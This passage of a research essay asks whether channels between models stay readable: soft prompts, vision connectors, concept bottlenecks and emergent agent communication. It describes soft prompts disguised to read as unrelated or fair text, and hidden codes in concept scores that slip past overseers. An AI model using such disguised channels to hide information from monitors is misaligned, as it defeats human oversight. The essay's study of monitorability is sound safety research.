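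Anchoring may also reduce performance. Sullivan and Koller prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and infer that models may have to become less monitorable for reward training to keep advancing the frontier. But their measure of drift covers the reasoning and the answer together. If people get a question wrong 10% of the time, a model that reasons in ordinary English but almost never makes their mistakes counts as having drifted, and its measured drift grows without limit as its error rate approaches zero. Sullivan and Koller reply that if a model reaches correct answers from reasoning that leads people to wrong ones, the reasoning must have changed its meaning. That is plausible for problems people can't solve, but it doesn't show that a model has to become harder to read to make fewer slips.

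A reader that does not adapt would also narrow the choice of codes. If the second agent always interprets the four words as English, only the English code earns the full reward, and a code that swaps two words earns 0.5. The fixed reader could be a person or a frozen model, but a frozen model responds to more than the plain meaning of its input, as Khashabi and colleagues showed with soft prompts.

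A discrete human vocabulary limits the options further. If the interface uses vectors and the receiver can adapt, infinitely many codes are equivalent, because the sender can rotate every vector and the receiver's first layer can rotate them back without changing the system's behaviour. Words can't vary continuously like this, and they already have meanings from pretraining. But all 24 codes use English words, so vocabulary alone doesn't determine what they mean.

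Labels on intermediate steps do determine which code the agents use, one meaning at a time. If training also rewards the first agent for writing "parser" when the bug is in the parser, 3! = 6 perfect codes remain. A second label leaves two, and a third leaves only English. But real interfaces carry many more than four meanings, and labels don't prevent a channel from carrying extra information alongside the labelled content.

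One way to stop agents from bypassing the interface is to train them on tasks they cannot solve without it. If the second agent has no other source of information, the message has to include the bug's location. This ensures coverage, but any of the 24 codes would meet the requirement, so it is not enough to make the message English.

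## Do adapters speak the language of the model they plug into?

A frozen language model cannot adjust to its adapter, but that doesn't necessarily force the adapter to use the language the model already knows. The model's first layer takes in vectors, and words account for very few of the vectors it can process.

### What training adjusts

A soft prompt's trained vectors sit in front of the input. Let M be the frozen model, x an input and y the correct output. Training looks for the prompt p that minimises the average of

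loss(M(p + x), y),

where "+" means "followed by" and the loss is low when M gives y a high probability. The error signal travels back through all of M's layers but changes only p. For GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, a prompt of 14 vectors has 14 × 1,280 = 17,920 adjustable numbers, compared with 774 million in the model.

A connector, the kind of adapter that feeds pictures to a language model, converts each of the image encoder's vectors v into h = proj(v). Training minimises

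−Σ log p(yₜ | picture, earlier words),

summed over the words yₜ of the correct caption. In the simplest version, only proj changes. A soft prompt is the same for every input, so it can at most describe a task, whereas a connector's vectors have to convey what is in a particular picture.

Some connectors bypass the language model's input. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes Flamingo, which adds attention layers inside a frozen language model so that text positions can attend to the image directly.

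Low-rank adapters (LoRA) change a model's computation without creating a message to read. They add the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W, which becomes W + BA. If W is 4,096 × 4,096 and the rank is 8, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. A developer can add BA into W and discard B and A. The adapter then has no output of its own, and its effects appear only in the model's ordinary activations and text.

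### A prompt that solves one task and spells another

To build soft prompts whose nearest words spelled unrelated text, Khashabi and colleagues used GPT-2 Large and five classification tasks, including sorting news by topic. They paired each task with 62 irrelevant texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large collection. Training then minimised

task loss + γ · ‖p − e‖² / L,

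where e holds the word vectors of the irrelevant text, L is its length in tokens and γ was 0.01.

The second term lowered accuracy only slightly, by half a point in classifying film reviews as positive or negative. One prompt sorted news with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest words exactly matched an instruction to draw a conclusion from two given facts. Another rated films on a five-point scale about as well as an ordinary soft prompt, although its nearest words were a line of C++ code that keeps a number within a range.

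Very short prompts were harder to disguise. With four tokens, the nearest words overlapped with the intended text by less than 60%, but with 14 or more the overlap was nearly perfect. The relative loss of accuracy fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

Khashabi and colleagues also pulled prompts towards correct descriptions of their tasks. These prompts lost about 1.5% of their accuracy on average, roughly the same as prompts pulled towards irrelevant text, so being close to a correct description gave no measurable advantage.

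In the examples, some task information may have leaked into the words. Where a prompt didn't match its text exactly, the stray word was "terrible" in several film prompts and "Category" in one news prompt. But "Messi" and "GoPro" also appeared, so a reader who didn't already know the task would have had trouble telling which words were clues.

These prompts started from the irrelevant text's vectors, and training kept them close, so they are weak evidence about ordinary soft prompts. Without the extra term, Khashabi and colleagues found that the nearest words were seemingly irrelevant to the task. Krojer and colleagues cite earlier work in which the nearest words were sometimes interpretable, though generic and only broadly related to the task. The words nearest to ordinary soft prompts therefore seem mostly uninformative. Deliberately misleading prompts matter more for security, because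 a vendor could sell a soft prompt that discriminates against a minority when ranking job applicants, even though its nearest words describe a fair procedure.

### Why a frozen reader accepts vectors that are not words

Each word's vector sits in a region of space that is closer to it than to any other word's vector. Khashabi and colleagues prove that, apart from degenerate cases, infinitely many vectors round to the same word. The important question is how much the model's behaviour can vary within one region.

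A vector's effect on later computation can vary a great deal while its closest word stays the same, because small changes add up over many dimensions. Suppose a later step adds up all 1,280 coordinates of a vector, each with a weight of +1 or −1. Moving every coordinate by 0.01 in the direction of its weight changes the total by 12.8, but moves the vector only 0.01 × √1,280, or about 0.36. If the next closest word is several units away, the closest word doesn't change. A real model stacks many nonlinear layers, and Khashabi and colleagues argue that this depth gives input vectors enormous influence over what follows.

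Pretraining does not stop adapters from using vectors that match no word. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, point out that a language model processes only word vectors during training and never learns about the space between them. Its behaviour there is a by-product of weights learned for other reasons. An adapter can exploit any useful behaviour it finds in that space, and doing so lowers its loss. They also note that replacing a soft prompt's vectors with their nearest words removes the whole improvement in performance. The improvement therefore depends on how the vectors differ from those words.

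This limits what a frozen reader can guarantee. Freezing the reader prevents it from developing a new code jointly with the sender, but the reader already responds to a vast number of signals that have no human meaning, and the sender can learn to produce them.

### Restricting the prompt to real words

One fix is to allow only actual words, so that a person reads exactly what the model receives. Patel and colleagues tried two methods for finding such prompts. The first, PEZ, adjusts vectors but rounds them to words each time before measuring the loss. On yes/no questions about a passage, it scored 38%, the same as no prompt, while soft prompts reached 62%. They suspect that the search failed to converge, so the 24-point gap is weak evidence of how good the best wording could have been.

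The second method, RLPrompt, trains a small network to write prompts and rewards it for the accuracy they produce. For a small version of GPT-2 classifying film reviews, the best five-token prompt, "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", reached 81% accuracy. A person can recognize each word but learns nothing about film reviews from the prompt.

Patel and colleagues then added a reward for low perplexity. Perplexity is

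exp(−average log probability per token)

according to a larger language model, so ordinary English scores low. Accuracy fell to 71%, and the sample prompt became "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely". With 15 tokens, accuracy fell from 78% to 69%, and the prompt mostly repeated "Manager". When perplexity was the only objective, accuracy was 50%, which is chance on this task.

The reward for lower perplexity made the prompts' words more predictable, with a ten-point loss in performance, but the prompts still didn't describe the task. A language model assigns "Manager" a fairly high probability after several repetitions of "Manager", however little the word conveys. In a second task, rewriting reviews in a different style, the same reward lowered the content score by about 10% and replaced fragments like "Ggrated" with words like "description". Individual words became easier to recognise,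 but the prompts still didn't read as instructions. All of these results come from very small models, and a stronger model that follows written instructions well might benefit less from gibberish prompts.

Translating the vectors afterwards is also difficult. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) describes InSPEcT, a method that inserts a soft prompt's activations into a second prompt that asks the model to describe the task. InSPEcT needs no training in principle, but it depends on a search that serves much the same purpose. According to the paper, there was no known dedicated translator model as of May 2026 that could reliably turn soft prompts into fluent text. Researchers have, however, trained adapters to describe other kinds of activations.

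### Pictures as input

Connectors have done better. The clearest early demonstration is *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, in which Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) trained a single linear layer between a frozen image encoder and the frozen 6-billion-parameter language model GPT-J. A linear layer can rotate, stretch and flatten the encoder's space, but it can't distinguish two things that the encoder represents identically. If a linear layer is enough for captioning, the encoder's space must already be organised in a way that the language model can use.

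Merullo and colleagues trained a linear layer to connect an image encoder to a language model, without changing either model. They compared encoders that had learned from full captions (CLIP), category labels (NF-ResNet) and images alone (BEIT). With CLIP and NF-ResNet, the linear layer was competitive with systems that also trained the encoder or the language model. BEIT conveyed properties such as whether an animal was large or small as well as the others did, but it was worse at conveying exact categories, such as hippo or elephant. Exposure to human categories during the encoder's training therefore made its information easier to transfer.

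A good caption doesn't show exactly what information the vectors contained. Merullo and colleagues warn that a model that recognises a beach may also mention someone building a sandcastle, only because the two often occur together in text. A good caption also doesn't show that the vectors resemble words, since GPT-2 classified reviews well from vectors that did not.

Researchers have disagreed about whether adapters speak the model's language. *LangBridge* (2025) found picture vectors close to related vocabulary words at the model's input, but Krojer and colleagues describe other work in which such matches were rare. Their own measurements suggest that the findings differ because the share of vectors with a fitting vocabulary word depends on the language model. The share for Llama 3 was 20–50%, between those for OLMo and Qwen2.

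Readings based on likely output words improve in later layers. For systems built on OLMo, they made sense for under 25% of picture vectors in the early layers and 60–80% near the end. But for one patch in a picture of printed text, this method returned "potato", a likely next word. Comparing the same patch with words in sentences returned "couch".

That third method, LatentLens, relies on how a word's vector changes as it passes through the layers. At the input, "clocks" always has the same vector. Several layers later, in "stone tower with gold clocks", its vector also reflects the tower and the gold. Krojer and colleagues stored vectors like these from about three million short image descriptions, at eight depths in each language model, and looked up the nearest ones for each picture vector.

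The best matches for picture vectors at the input mostly came from the middle of the model, around layers 8 to 16. Picture vectors also changed less than text vectors as they passed through the model. Their similarity to their starting point often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers, while that of text vectors often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. So the connector's output resembles the model's internal representation of words in context more than its vocabulary. Someone who compares the output only with the vocabulary could wrongly conclude that it is unreadable.

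### The training task matters more than the connector

The captioning loss uses no labels for the picture vectors themselves, such as the human concept labels a developer might train a layer on. To find out what made the vectors readable, Krojer and colleagues retrained one system, OLMo with CLIP, in several ways. The table shows the share of vectors that LatentLens made interpretable, and how many of the five nearest words matched those from the original run.

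| Training | Interpretable | Nearest words in common (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original: detailed captions, frozen language model | 72.3% | – |
| Different random seed | 72.7% | 2.5 |
| Linear connector | 72.1% | 2.1 |
| One-sentence captions | 69.8% | 1.8 |
| Captions, language model also trained | 77.8% | 1.9 |
| "Top" or "bottom" answers, frozen language model | 38.1% | 0.0 |
| "Top" or "bottom" answers, language model also trained | 42.1% | 0.0 |

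In the last two rows, the system learned to answer questions like "Where is the dog?" with one of two words. Readability dropped by 30 points or more, and the vectors that still counted as interpretable matched a few generic words such as "upper" and "background". Freezing the language model in one of these runs did not prevent this drop. When the system was trained on captions, letting the language model change made the vectors slightly more readable.

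A plausible explanation is that a caption has to name what is in the picture. The language model can already turn its internal representation of a clock into the word "clock", so the connector can easily lower the loss by producing something close to that representation. Training on top-or-bottom answers doesn't reward naming anything. The system presumably still has to detect the dog to locate it, so the information may remain in a form that doesn't resemble words. If so, legibility fell much further than coverage.

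Readability also appeared gradually. After 100 training steps, only 12% of vectors were interpretable, a useful baseline for how often the test passes vectors from a nearly untrained connector. The share reached 75% after 6,000 steps and ended at 71%. Runs with different seeds shared only half of their nearest words, although the concepts were similar, so training on captioning evidently narrows the range of possible codes without fixing every word.

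Readable vectors don't imply a better system. Connectors for DINOv2, an image encoder trained without any text, produced vectors about as interpretable as the others, but captions from those systems averaged 4.4 out of 10 for quality, compared with 6.8 for systems whose encoders were trained with text. The share of interpretable vectors also varies between finished products. LatentLens made 86% of vectors interpretable in the 7-billion-parameter Molmo and 78% in Molmo-72B, but only 33–35% in the two other large systems, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

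The main gap in this evidence is that Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the meaning of the words they found for a vector affects what the system does with it. A vector near "clocks" could also carry details that matter more to the answer, as happened with the soft prompts. Even so, the captioning results are more encouraging, because nobody pushed these vectors towards the matching words.

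### Building the message out of words

A developer can also force a connector's output to stay near the vocabulary. Masry, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *AlignVLM*, built a connector that can only output weighted averages of word vectors. For an image vector f, it computes

p = softmax(LayerNorm(W₂ · LayerNorm(W₁ f)))

h = Σ pᵥ eᵥ.

W₁ converts f to the size of a word vector, and W₂ gives every word in the vocabulary a score. LayerNorm rescales the numbers, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output h is the weighted average of all the word vectors eᵥ. W₂ starts as a copy of the matrix that the language model uses to score its output words, which makes the connector more likely to reuse those words' meanings.

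The constraint improved performance. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and identical training data, the constrained system averaged 58.81 over nine tests of document understanding, compared with 53.06 for a system with an ordinary connector. With much less training data, the constrained system scored 59.32 on four such tests and the ordinary one scored 40.61. Adding strong random noise to the image vectors lowered the constrained system's score by 1.67 points and the ordinary one's by 25.54. Masry and colleagues attribute these gains to keeping the input in a region that the language model already handles well. But training also adjusted the language model, which could have adapted to the mixtures, so the gains don't show how well a fully frozen language model would handle them.

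It is much less clear that the mixtures are readable. Across all the patches in 100 document images, the highest average weight for any word was 0.0118. This average can't establish Masry and colleagues' conclusion that a patch contains too much information to map to one or a few words. If every patch put all its weight on a single word, and 100 different words were equally common, each word's average weight would still be only 0.01.

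They also found that the connector gave meaningful weight to only about 3,400 of the 128,000 words in the vocabulary, and that removing all the others lowered the score only from 58.81 to 58.69. If the weights labeled what is on the page, documents full of names and technical terms would probably need more of the vocabulary. The 3,400 words look more like a set of coordinates that the connector combines to reach whatever point it needs in the embedding space.

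This is geometrically possible because the vectors in this Llama model have 3,072 dimensions, and 3,073 points are enough to enclose a region that extends in all of them. A weighted average of 3,400 word vectors can therefore move in every direction, as a soft prompt can, provided it stays inside that region. Khashabi and colleagues had already noted that searching over word probabilities is much like searching over the vectors directly.

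The weights are also ambiguous. Suppose "small", "medium" and "large" lay at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. An equal mixture of "small" and "large" would land at 1, where "medium" is. An overseer reading the weights would see two opposite words, but the language model receives only the final vector, so it could not distinguish the mixture from "medium".

Some of the weights follow a pattern. When Masry and colleagues looked at the top words for small image crops, blank areas tended to produce commas and full stops, perhaps because white space separates parts of a page as punctuation separates parts of a sentence. A person could learn to read a comma as a blank margin, but only by working out that convention from examples. Researchers could measure how much of the message the words carry by replacing each mixture with the word that has the largest weight and seeing how far accuracy falls.

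## Do human labels keep an intermediate layer readable?

A developer can decide in advance what each number in a layer should mean and train the layer on labelled examples. In a concept bottleneck model, for example, one network predicts concepts that people have named, such as wing colour or beak shape, and a second network predicts the answer from those predictions alone.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built these models for two tasks. The first was identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, with 112 yes-or-no attributes as the concepts. The second was grading arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs, as the concepts.

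### Three ways to train the two stages

Let x be the image, c its true concept labels and y the right answer. The first network, g, predicts the concepts, and the second, f, turns them into an answer. L_C measures the error in the predicted concepts, and L_Y measures the error in the answer.

Independent training fits each network to human labels separately:

g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c), and f minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y).

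During training f sees only true concepts, although in use it has to work from g's predictions. Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits f to g's output:

f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y).

Joint training adjusts both networks at once to minimise

Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L_C(g(x), c)],

where λ sets the price of a wrong concept. Only in joint training does an error in the final answer change how g predicts the concepts.

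| Training | Species correct | Bird concepts correct | Knee grade error | Knee concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 80.1% | 96.9% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| No concept labels | 82.5% | 90.7% | 0.441 | 0.680 |

The knee columns give root-mean-square errors, so lower is better. The last row is an ordinary network, and its concept figures come from linear probes that Koh and colleagues fitted to its activations after training. Training with concept labels produced more accurate concepts than probing for them later. It lowered task accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points on birds but did not worsen predictions on knees.

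Because f uses only the concepts, a person can overrule one and see how the answer changes. Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with their true labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the grade error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model did best with all ten corrected, which makes sense because its second stage had learned from true concepts. But a joint model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when given the true knee concepts. Corrections didn't help the joint bird model either, though Koh and colleagues suspect this was partly because they inserted the corrections crudely.

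### How a correct label can hide a code

A concept score usually lies between 0 and 1, and people read anything above 0.5 as a yes. Suppose two equally common species, A and B, both have brown wings and share every other labelled attribute. If f received only a yes or no for each concept, it could distinguish them no better than chance.

In joint training, g can give A's wings a score of 0.81 and B's a score of 0.89. Both scores count as "brown wings", so the concept is marked correct for both birds. But f can learn to answer A when the score is below 0.85 and B when it is above. The score still indicates wing colour, but it also indicates the species. Researchers call this extra information concept leakage.

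The code lowers the joint loss. The usual loss for a true concept with score s is −ln s, which averages 0.164 for scores of 0.81 and 0.89, compared with 0.010 if both scores are 0.99. Guessing between two species gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, which the code reduces almost to zero. At λ = 0.01, the code therefore reduces the species loss by about 0.69 and increases the weighted concept loss by about 0.0015.

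If λ were above 4.5, this code would no longer lower the total loss. But g could output 0.98 and 0.99 instead, which would lower the total loss until λ passed 130, provided that f could distinguish the two scores. f can do this easily if it reads logits, the raw scores before the network squeezes them into probabilities. The logits for 0.98 and 0.99 are 3.89 and 4.60, slightly further apart than those for 0.81 and 0.89.

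Leakage can also arise without any pressure on g. If A's wings are a paler brown, a sequentially trained g may give "brown wings" a lower probability for A, and f can learn to use that difference. Independent training prevents this because f trains only on zeros and ones.

A correction can also backfire in this example. If an expert looks at a bird of species A and confirms that its wings are brown, the score changes from 0.81 to 1, and f then answers B. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical version. A model recommends cancer treatment from concepts that describe a local biopsy, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the score for tumour grade comes to include hidden information about spread, a doctor who corrects the grade also alters that information.

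### Evidence that real models do this

An early test used artificial data in which the concept labels had nothing to do with the answer. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that models with soft scores were still highly accurate on such data. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 reduced accuracy to about 50%, the level expected when the labels are unrelated to the answer.

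Parisini and colleagues found a more worrying case on pictures of simple 3D shapes. They compared two jointly trained models that got essentially every concept and every answer right. When they replaced the soft scores with the true zeros and ones, one model's task accuracy stayed at 100%, but that of the other, trained with λ = 0.01 instead of 0.1, dropped to about 33%, even though the scores had already been on the right side of 0.5. An overseer who checked only concept and task accuracy would have missed this problem.

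To detect such cases, Parisini and colleagues compare how much a predicted concept ĉ reveals about the answer with how much its true label c reveals:

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)).

I is mutual information, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone sees the concepts. In the two-species example, H(y) is 1 bit. CTL is 1 because the score for brown wings fully identifies the species, while the true label gives no information about it. A companion metric measures how much information concepts carry about each other. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and the damage done by inserting true concepts ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

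*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a different check. It takes the concepts least related to the answer and tests whether the model's scores for them predict the answer better than their true labels do. Its example is a model that classifies people as male or female and encodes the name of a basketball team in the score for "young".

All of these measures depend on estimates. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of their measure depended on which classifier they used to compute it.

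A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage (CTL) scores of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck and 0.002 for an energy-based design, from one training run of each. The energy-based model scored lower because it predicted the answer directly from the image, bypassing its concepts. Its concepts were legible, but their coverage was close to zero.

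Parisini and colleagues traced leakage to several causes. Weak concept supervision increased it, but raising λ never eliminated it, and values above about 10 often impaired task learning. Models that passed logits to the second stage leaked more than those that passed probabilities. Removing some of the labelled concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and giving f too simple a form for the task increased it in 7 of 9. In both cases, the model can't perform the task well from the labelled concepts alone, so encoding extra information in the scores reduces the training loss more.

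### What the remedies cost

The strictest remedy for leakage combines independent training with hard concepts, which are concept scores rounded to 0 or 1. Parisini and colleagues measured leakage close to zero in such models on every dataset they tried.

Rounding alone doesn't prevent leakage. Eight yes-or-no concepts have 256 combinations, enough to give each of 200 species its own. If f learns from g's predictions, the pattern of those predictions can still reveal the species, even when the concepts' true values are irrelevant to the answer. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes this kind of leakage through irrelevant hard concepts. Training f on the true concept values prevents it, because f then can't learn the pattern in g's predictions.

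How much accuracy independent training loses depends on the concept list. The bird attributes are unusually complete. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels by majority vote, and Parisini and colleagues found that a classifier given the true attributes identified every species. Even so, independent training was 4 points less accurate than joint training. The gap is much larger when concepts are missing. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports that the independently trained model's accuracy fell to 47.6% with only 22 of the 112 attributes.

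One response is to add a side channel, which carries the missing information to f as extra, unlabelled numbers alongside the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga added 500 such numbers to the 22-concept model and reached 73.3%, with concept predictions about as good as before.

A side channel can make corrections useless if f learns to ignore the labelled concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore added another loss, which measures the error in the answer after replacing every predicted concept with its true value:

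L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y).

Here g(x | C := c) is g's output with the concepts replaced by their true values and the side channel left unchanged. Because f receives the correct concepts during training, it does better if it uses them and takes only the missing information from the side channel. When this loss was weighted heavily, correcting concepts improved the answers again. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species were also among the five largest in the independently trained model. Two independently trained models that started from different random seeds shared 4.5.

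Espinosa Zarlenga calls this benign leakage and argues that a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than one from an inaccurate model. Parisini and colleagues, by contrast, think a task is unsuitable for a concept-based approach if the labelled concepts are insufficient and nobody can supply more.

The disagreement is partly about what the concepts are for. The side channel works well for a birdwatcher who wants to correct the model's view of a wing, but not for an overseer who wants to know everything that influenced a decision, because 26 points of accuracy seem to depend largely on 500 unnamed numbers. Comparing the five largest weights doesn't settle this, since hundreds of smaller weights can together outweigh them. Espinosa Zarlenga also doesn't resolve the concern that leaked information may help models exploit accidental correlations, arguing that neural networks in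 general have this problem.

Concept embedding models give each concept a vector instead of a single score, which leaves far more room for unlabelled information. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier finding that removing up to 90% of the bird attributes left these models' accuracy essentially unchanged. The remaining concept vectors must have carried much of the information that the missing labels would have supplied.

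A newer alternative widens the bottleneck by using ordinary language. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a frozen model describes an image in several captions, and a separate classifier learns to predict the answer from the text alone. The classifier's errors can't change the captions. Because it learns from the captioning model's output, it could still pick up accidental patterns in the wording, much as f can exploit accidental differences in scores under sequential training.

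### Concept bottlenecks in language models

A language model needs a far longer list of concepts than a bird classifier, and nobody can write down everything that matters for predicting the next word. Some designs reduce the need for labels. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) lets a model learn its own concept dimensions at several layers, but people then have to work out what each one means. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes other designs that use a side channel and train it adversarially to remove any information about the labelled concepts. This should stop the side channel from undoing a correction, but it doesn't limit what else can pass through.

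The largest test of labels is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) used AI to compile a library of over 33,000 concepts and to label more than a trillion tokens of training text. In a blind comparison, people rated the AI-written concept names 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

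Steerling's concept layer sits just before the output and replaces the transformer's final vector with a sum:

h = k + u + ε.

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts. The second, u, is the same kind of sum for about three times as many unnamed concepts, which the model learns on its own. The remainder, ε, is what those two parts don't reproduce. Since the output layer is linear, the score of every possible next token splits exactly into contributions from the three parts.

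An exact split doesn't guarantee that the names are accurate. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a concept named "sports" could also carry information about gender, in which case the sums would still be correct but the name would be incomplete. The labels leave room for this. They mark only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the training loss compares each label with

1 − Π(1 − kₜ),

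where kₜ is the concept's score at token t. If one token has a score of 1, the whole expression equals 1 whatever the other scores are. Those other scores are then free to carry something else.

To discourage leakage, Madsen and colleagues fed the true labels forward in place of the predicted concepts. They did this all the time at first, half the time later in pretraining, and never by the end of a second training stage. Late in pretraining, the named and unnamed parts began to carry overlapping information. Madsen and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's growing reliance on its own predictions and partly to a training schedule that hid too much of the text. A revised penalty later reduced the overlap by 19%. None of their four interpretability measures tests for hidden information in a named concept's score, which is a separate problem from overlap between the two parts.

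Madsen and colleagues' measure of "concept contribution" was 0.876, but it counts named and unnamed concepts together. If named concepts contributed 1 unit to a token's score, unnamed concepts 6 and the remainder 1, the measure would be 7/8, or 0.875, even though named concepts contributed only an eighth of the total. Removing the remainder would have raised the measure to 1 automatically, but Madsen and colleagues kept it because removing it made the model noticeably less capable.

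It's hard to tell how much the whole concept layer reduced performance. Steerling averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2 and 67.3. Those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the concept layer and less training. In smaller models trained with and without the layer, Madsen and colleagues found only a small difference in how quickly performance improved with more computing power.

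## Do agents rewarded for success keep using human language?

Human labels tie the numbers in a layer to named concepts. Agents that send each other messages usually learn without such labels, from a reward that depends on what the receiving agent does. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers tested how this kind of reward affects the messages, first with agents that had no language and then with agents that had already learned English. In more recent systems, language models pass vectors directly to each other instead of messages.

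### Agents that start without a language

Brandizzi describes one aim of this research as an artificial language that would come to resemble human language. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) tested whether this happens without help. In their game, an answerer sees an object with one of four colours, four styles and four shapes, which makes 64 possible objects. A questioner can't see the object but has to name two of its attributes, such as its colour and shape. The questioner sends one symbol, the answerer replies with one, and they repeat this once before the questioner guesses. The symbols have no meaning at the start. Both agents earn 1 if the questioner gets both attributes right and −10 otherwise.

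Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest. The agents always ended up handling the training objects perfectly, but their codes differed greatly in how well they extended to new objects.

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer's memory of the first round | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
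| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pair of symbols. A filled red triangle could be "14, 31" or "40, 1". No part of either pair stood for red, so the agents had no code for a combination of attributes they hadn't seen in training.

The agents had three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, exactly enough to give each of the three attributes and their twelve values its own symbol. Instead, the questioner used its first symbol to name a pair of attributes, and its second carried no consistent meaning. The answerer then had to convey one of 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, and two replies with twelve possible symbols each gave it 144 possibilities. It spread the 16 combinations over these possibilities arbitrarily, so a symbol's meaning depended on the question, the round and the other reply.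 Kottur and colleagues found this code very difficult to interpret, although its vocabulary was much smaller.

The third setting cut the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. Without memory, the answerer can't tell the second round from the first, so its reply can depend only on the object and the current question. The questioner therefore has to ask about one attribute at a time. It settled on Y for shape, X for colour and Z for style, and a reply of 1 meant "triangle" after Y and "blue" after X. A person could write this code down as a dictionary of three questions and twelve answers. Because vocabulary and memory changed together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The test was also small, with about 13 new objects and six possible tasks for each.

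In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues studied the length of invented messages. A speaker received one of 1,000 items and sent a string of up to 30 symbols, which a listener used to identify the item. As with words, some items came up far more often than others. The most common made up 13% of the inputs, a thousand times the share of the rarest.

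In human languages, common words tend to be short. The agents instead gave the most common items the longest messages, often filling them by repeating the same symbol. Their messages averaged 29.40 symbols, almost the maximum. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, the most efficient code for this game would average 2.29 symbols per message, and common English words average 3.68 on the same measure.

The speaker was not penalized for long messages, and they made the listener's task easier. Chaabouni and colleagues gave untrained listeners messages from various codes and measured how far apart the messages lay in the listeners' internal vectors. The agents' long messages were easier to tell apart than random typing, the most efficient code, or human words. Untrained speakers did not prefer long messages, so the pressure toward length evidently came from the listener.

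The researchers then added 0.5 to the training loss for every symbol in a message. The average length fell to 7.22, and the most common items now had the shortest messages, which is a well-known statistical pattern in human language. But fewer training runs succeeded, and larger penalties reduced the success rate further. The messages were also no easier to understand. A reader would still need a dictionary with 1,000 entries, because the items had no attributes that a message could describe separately. Removing the answerer's memory had given Kottur's agents a code with parts that a person could learn. Neither change could have produced English, because the agents had never encountered any.

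*On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in a game of describing objects with six properties, agents needed far fewer human examples when they learned from all of them before playing than when they invented a code first. Some researchers had hoped to use the second order, letting agents invent a language and then connecting it with human language. A smaller experiment, with ten values of a single property, suggests why learning from humans first worked better. Agents that had first learned the human words for a few values made sensible guesses about unfamiliar words while playing. When agents had already invented a code, the human examples corrected only the words that appeared in those examples.

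### Agents that start in English

Learning English first doesn't guarantee that agents will keep it. Lee and colleagues trained a French-to-English agent and an English-to-German agent separately on translated talks. They then joined the two into a chain and trained it on French and German picture captions. The first agent's reward was

R = log p(German caption | English message),

where p is the probability that the second agent gives to the correct German caption after reading the message. The second agent trained to raise the same probability, so each could adapt to the other. Human English captions played no part in this stage, and Lee and colleagues used them only to measure how far the messages had moved. They also had to cap each message at the length of the French sentence, because the first agent otherwise tended to repeat the same token over and over, much as Chaabouni's speakers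 did.

The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations. The ranges cover four language models that Lee and colleagues used to judge whether the English was likely.

| Training on captions | English message | German result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second agent only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents, reward for German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Added reward for matching the picture | 14.20 | 26.23 |
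| Added reward for likely English | 21.63–25.05 | 26.88–27.67 |
| Both added rewards | 23.65–26.24 | 27.82–28.08 |

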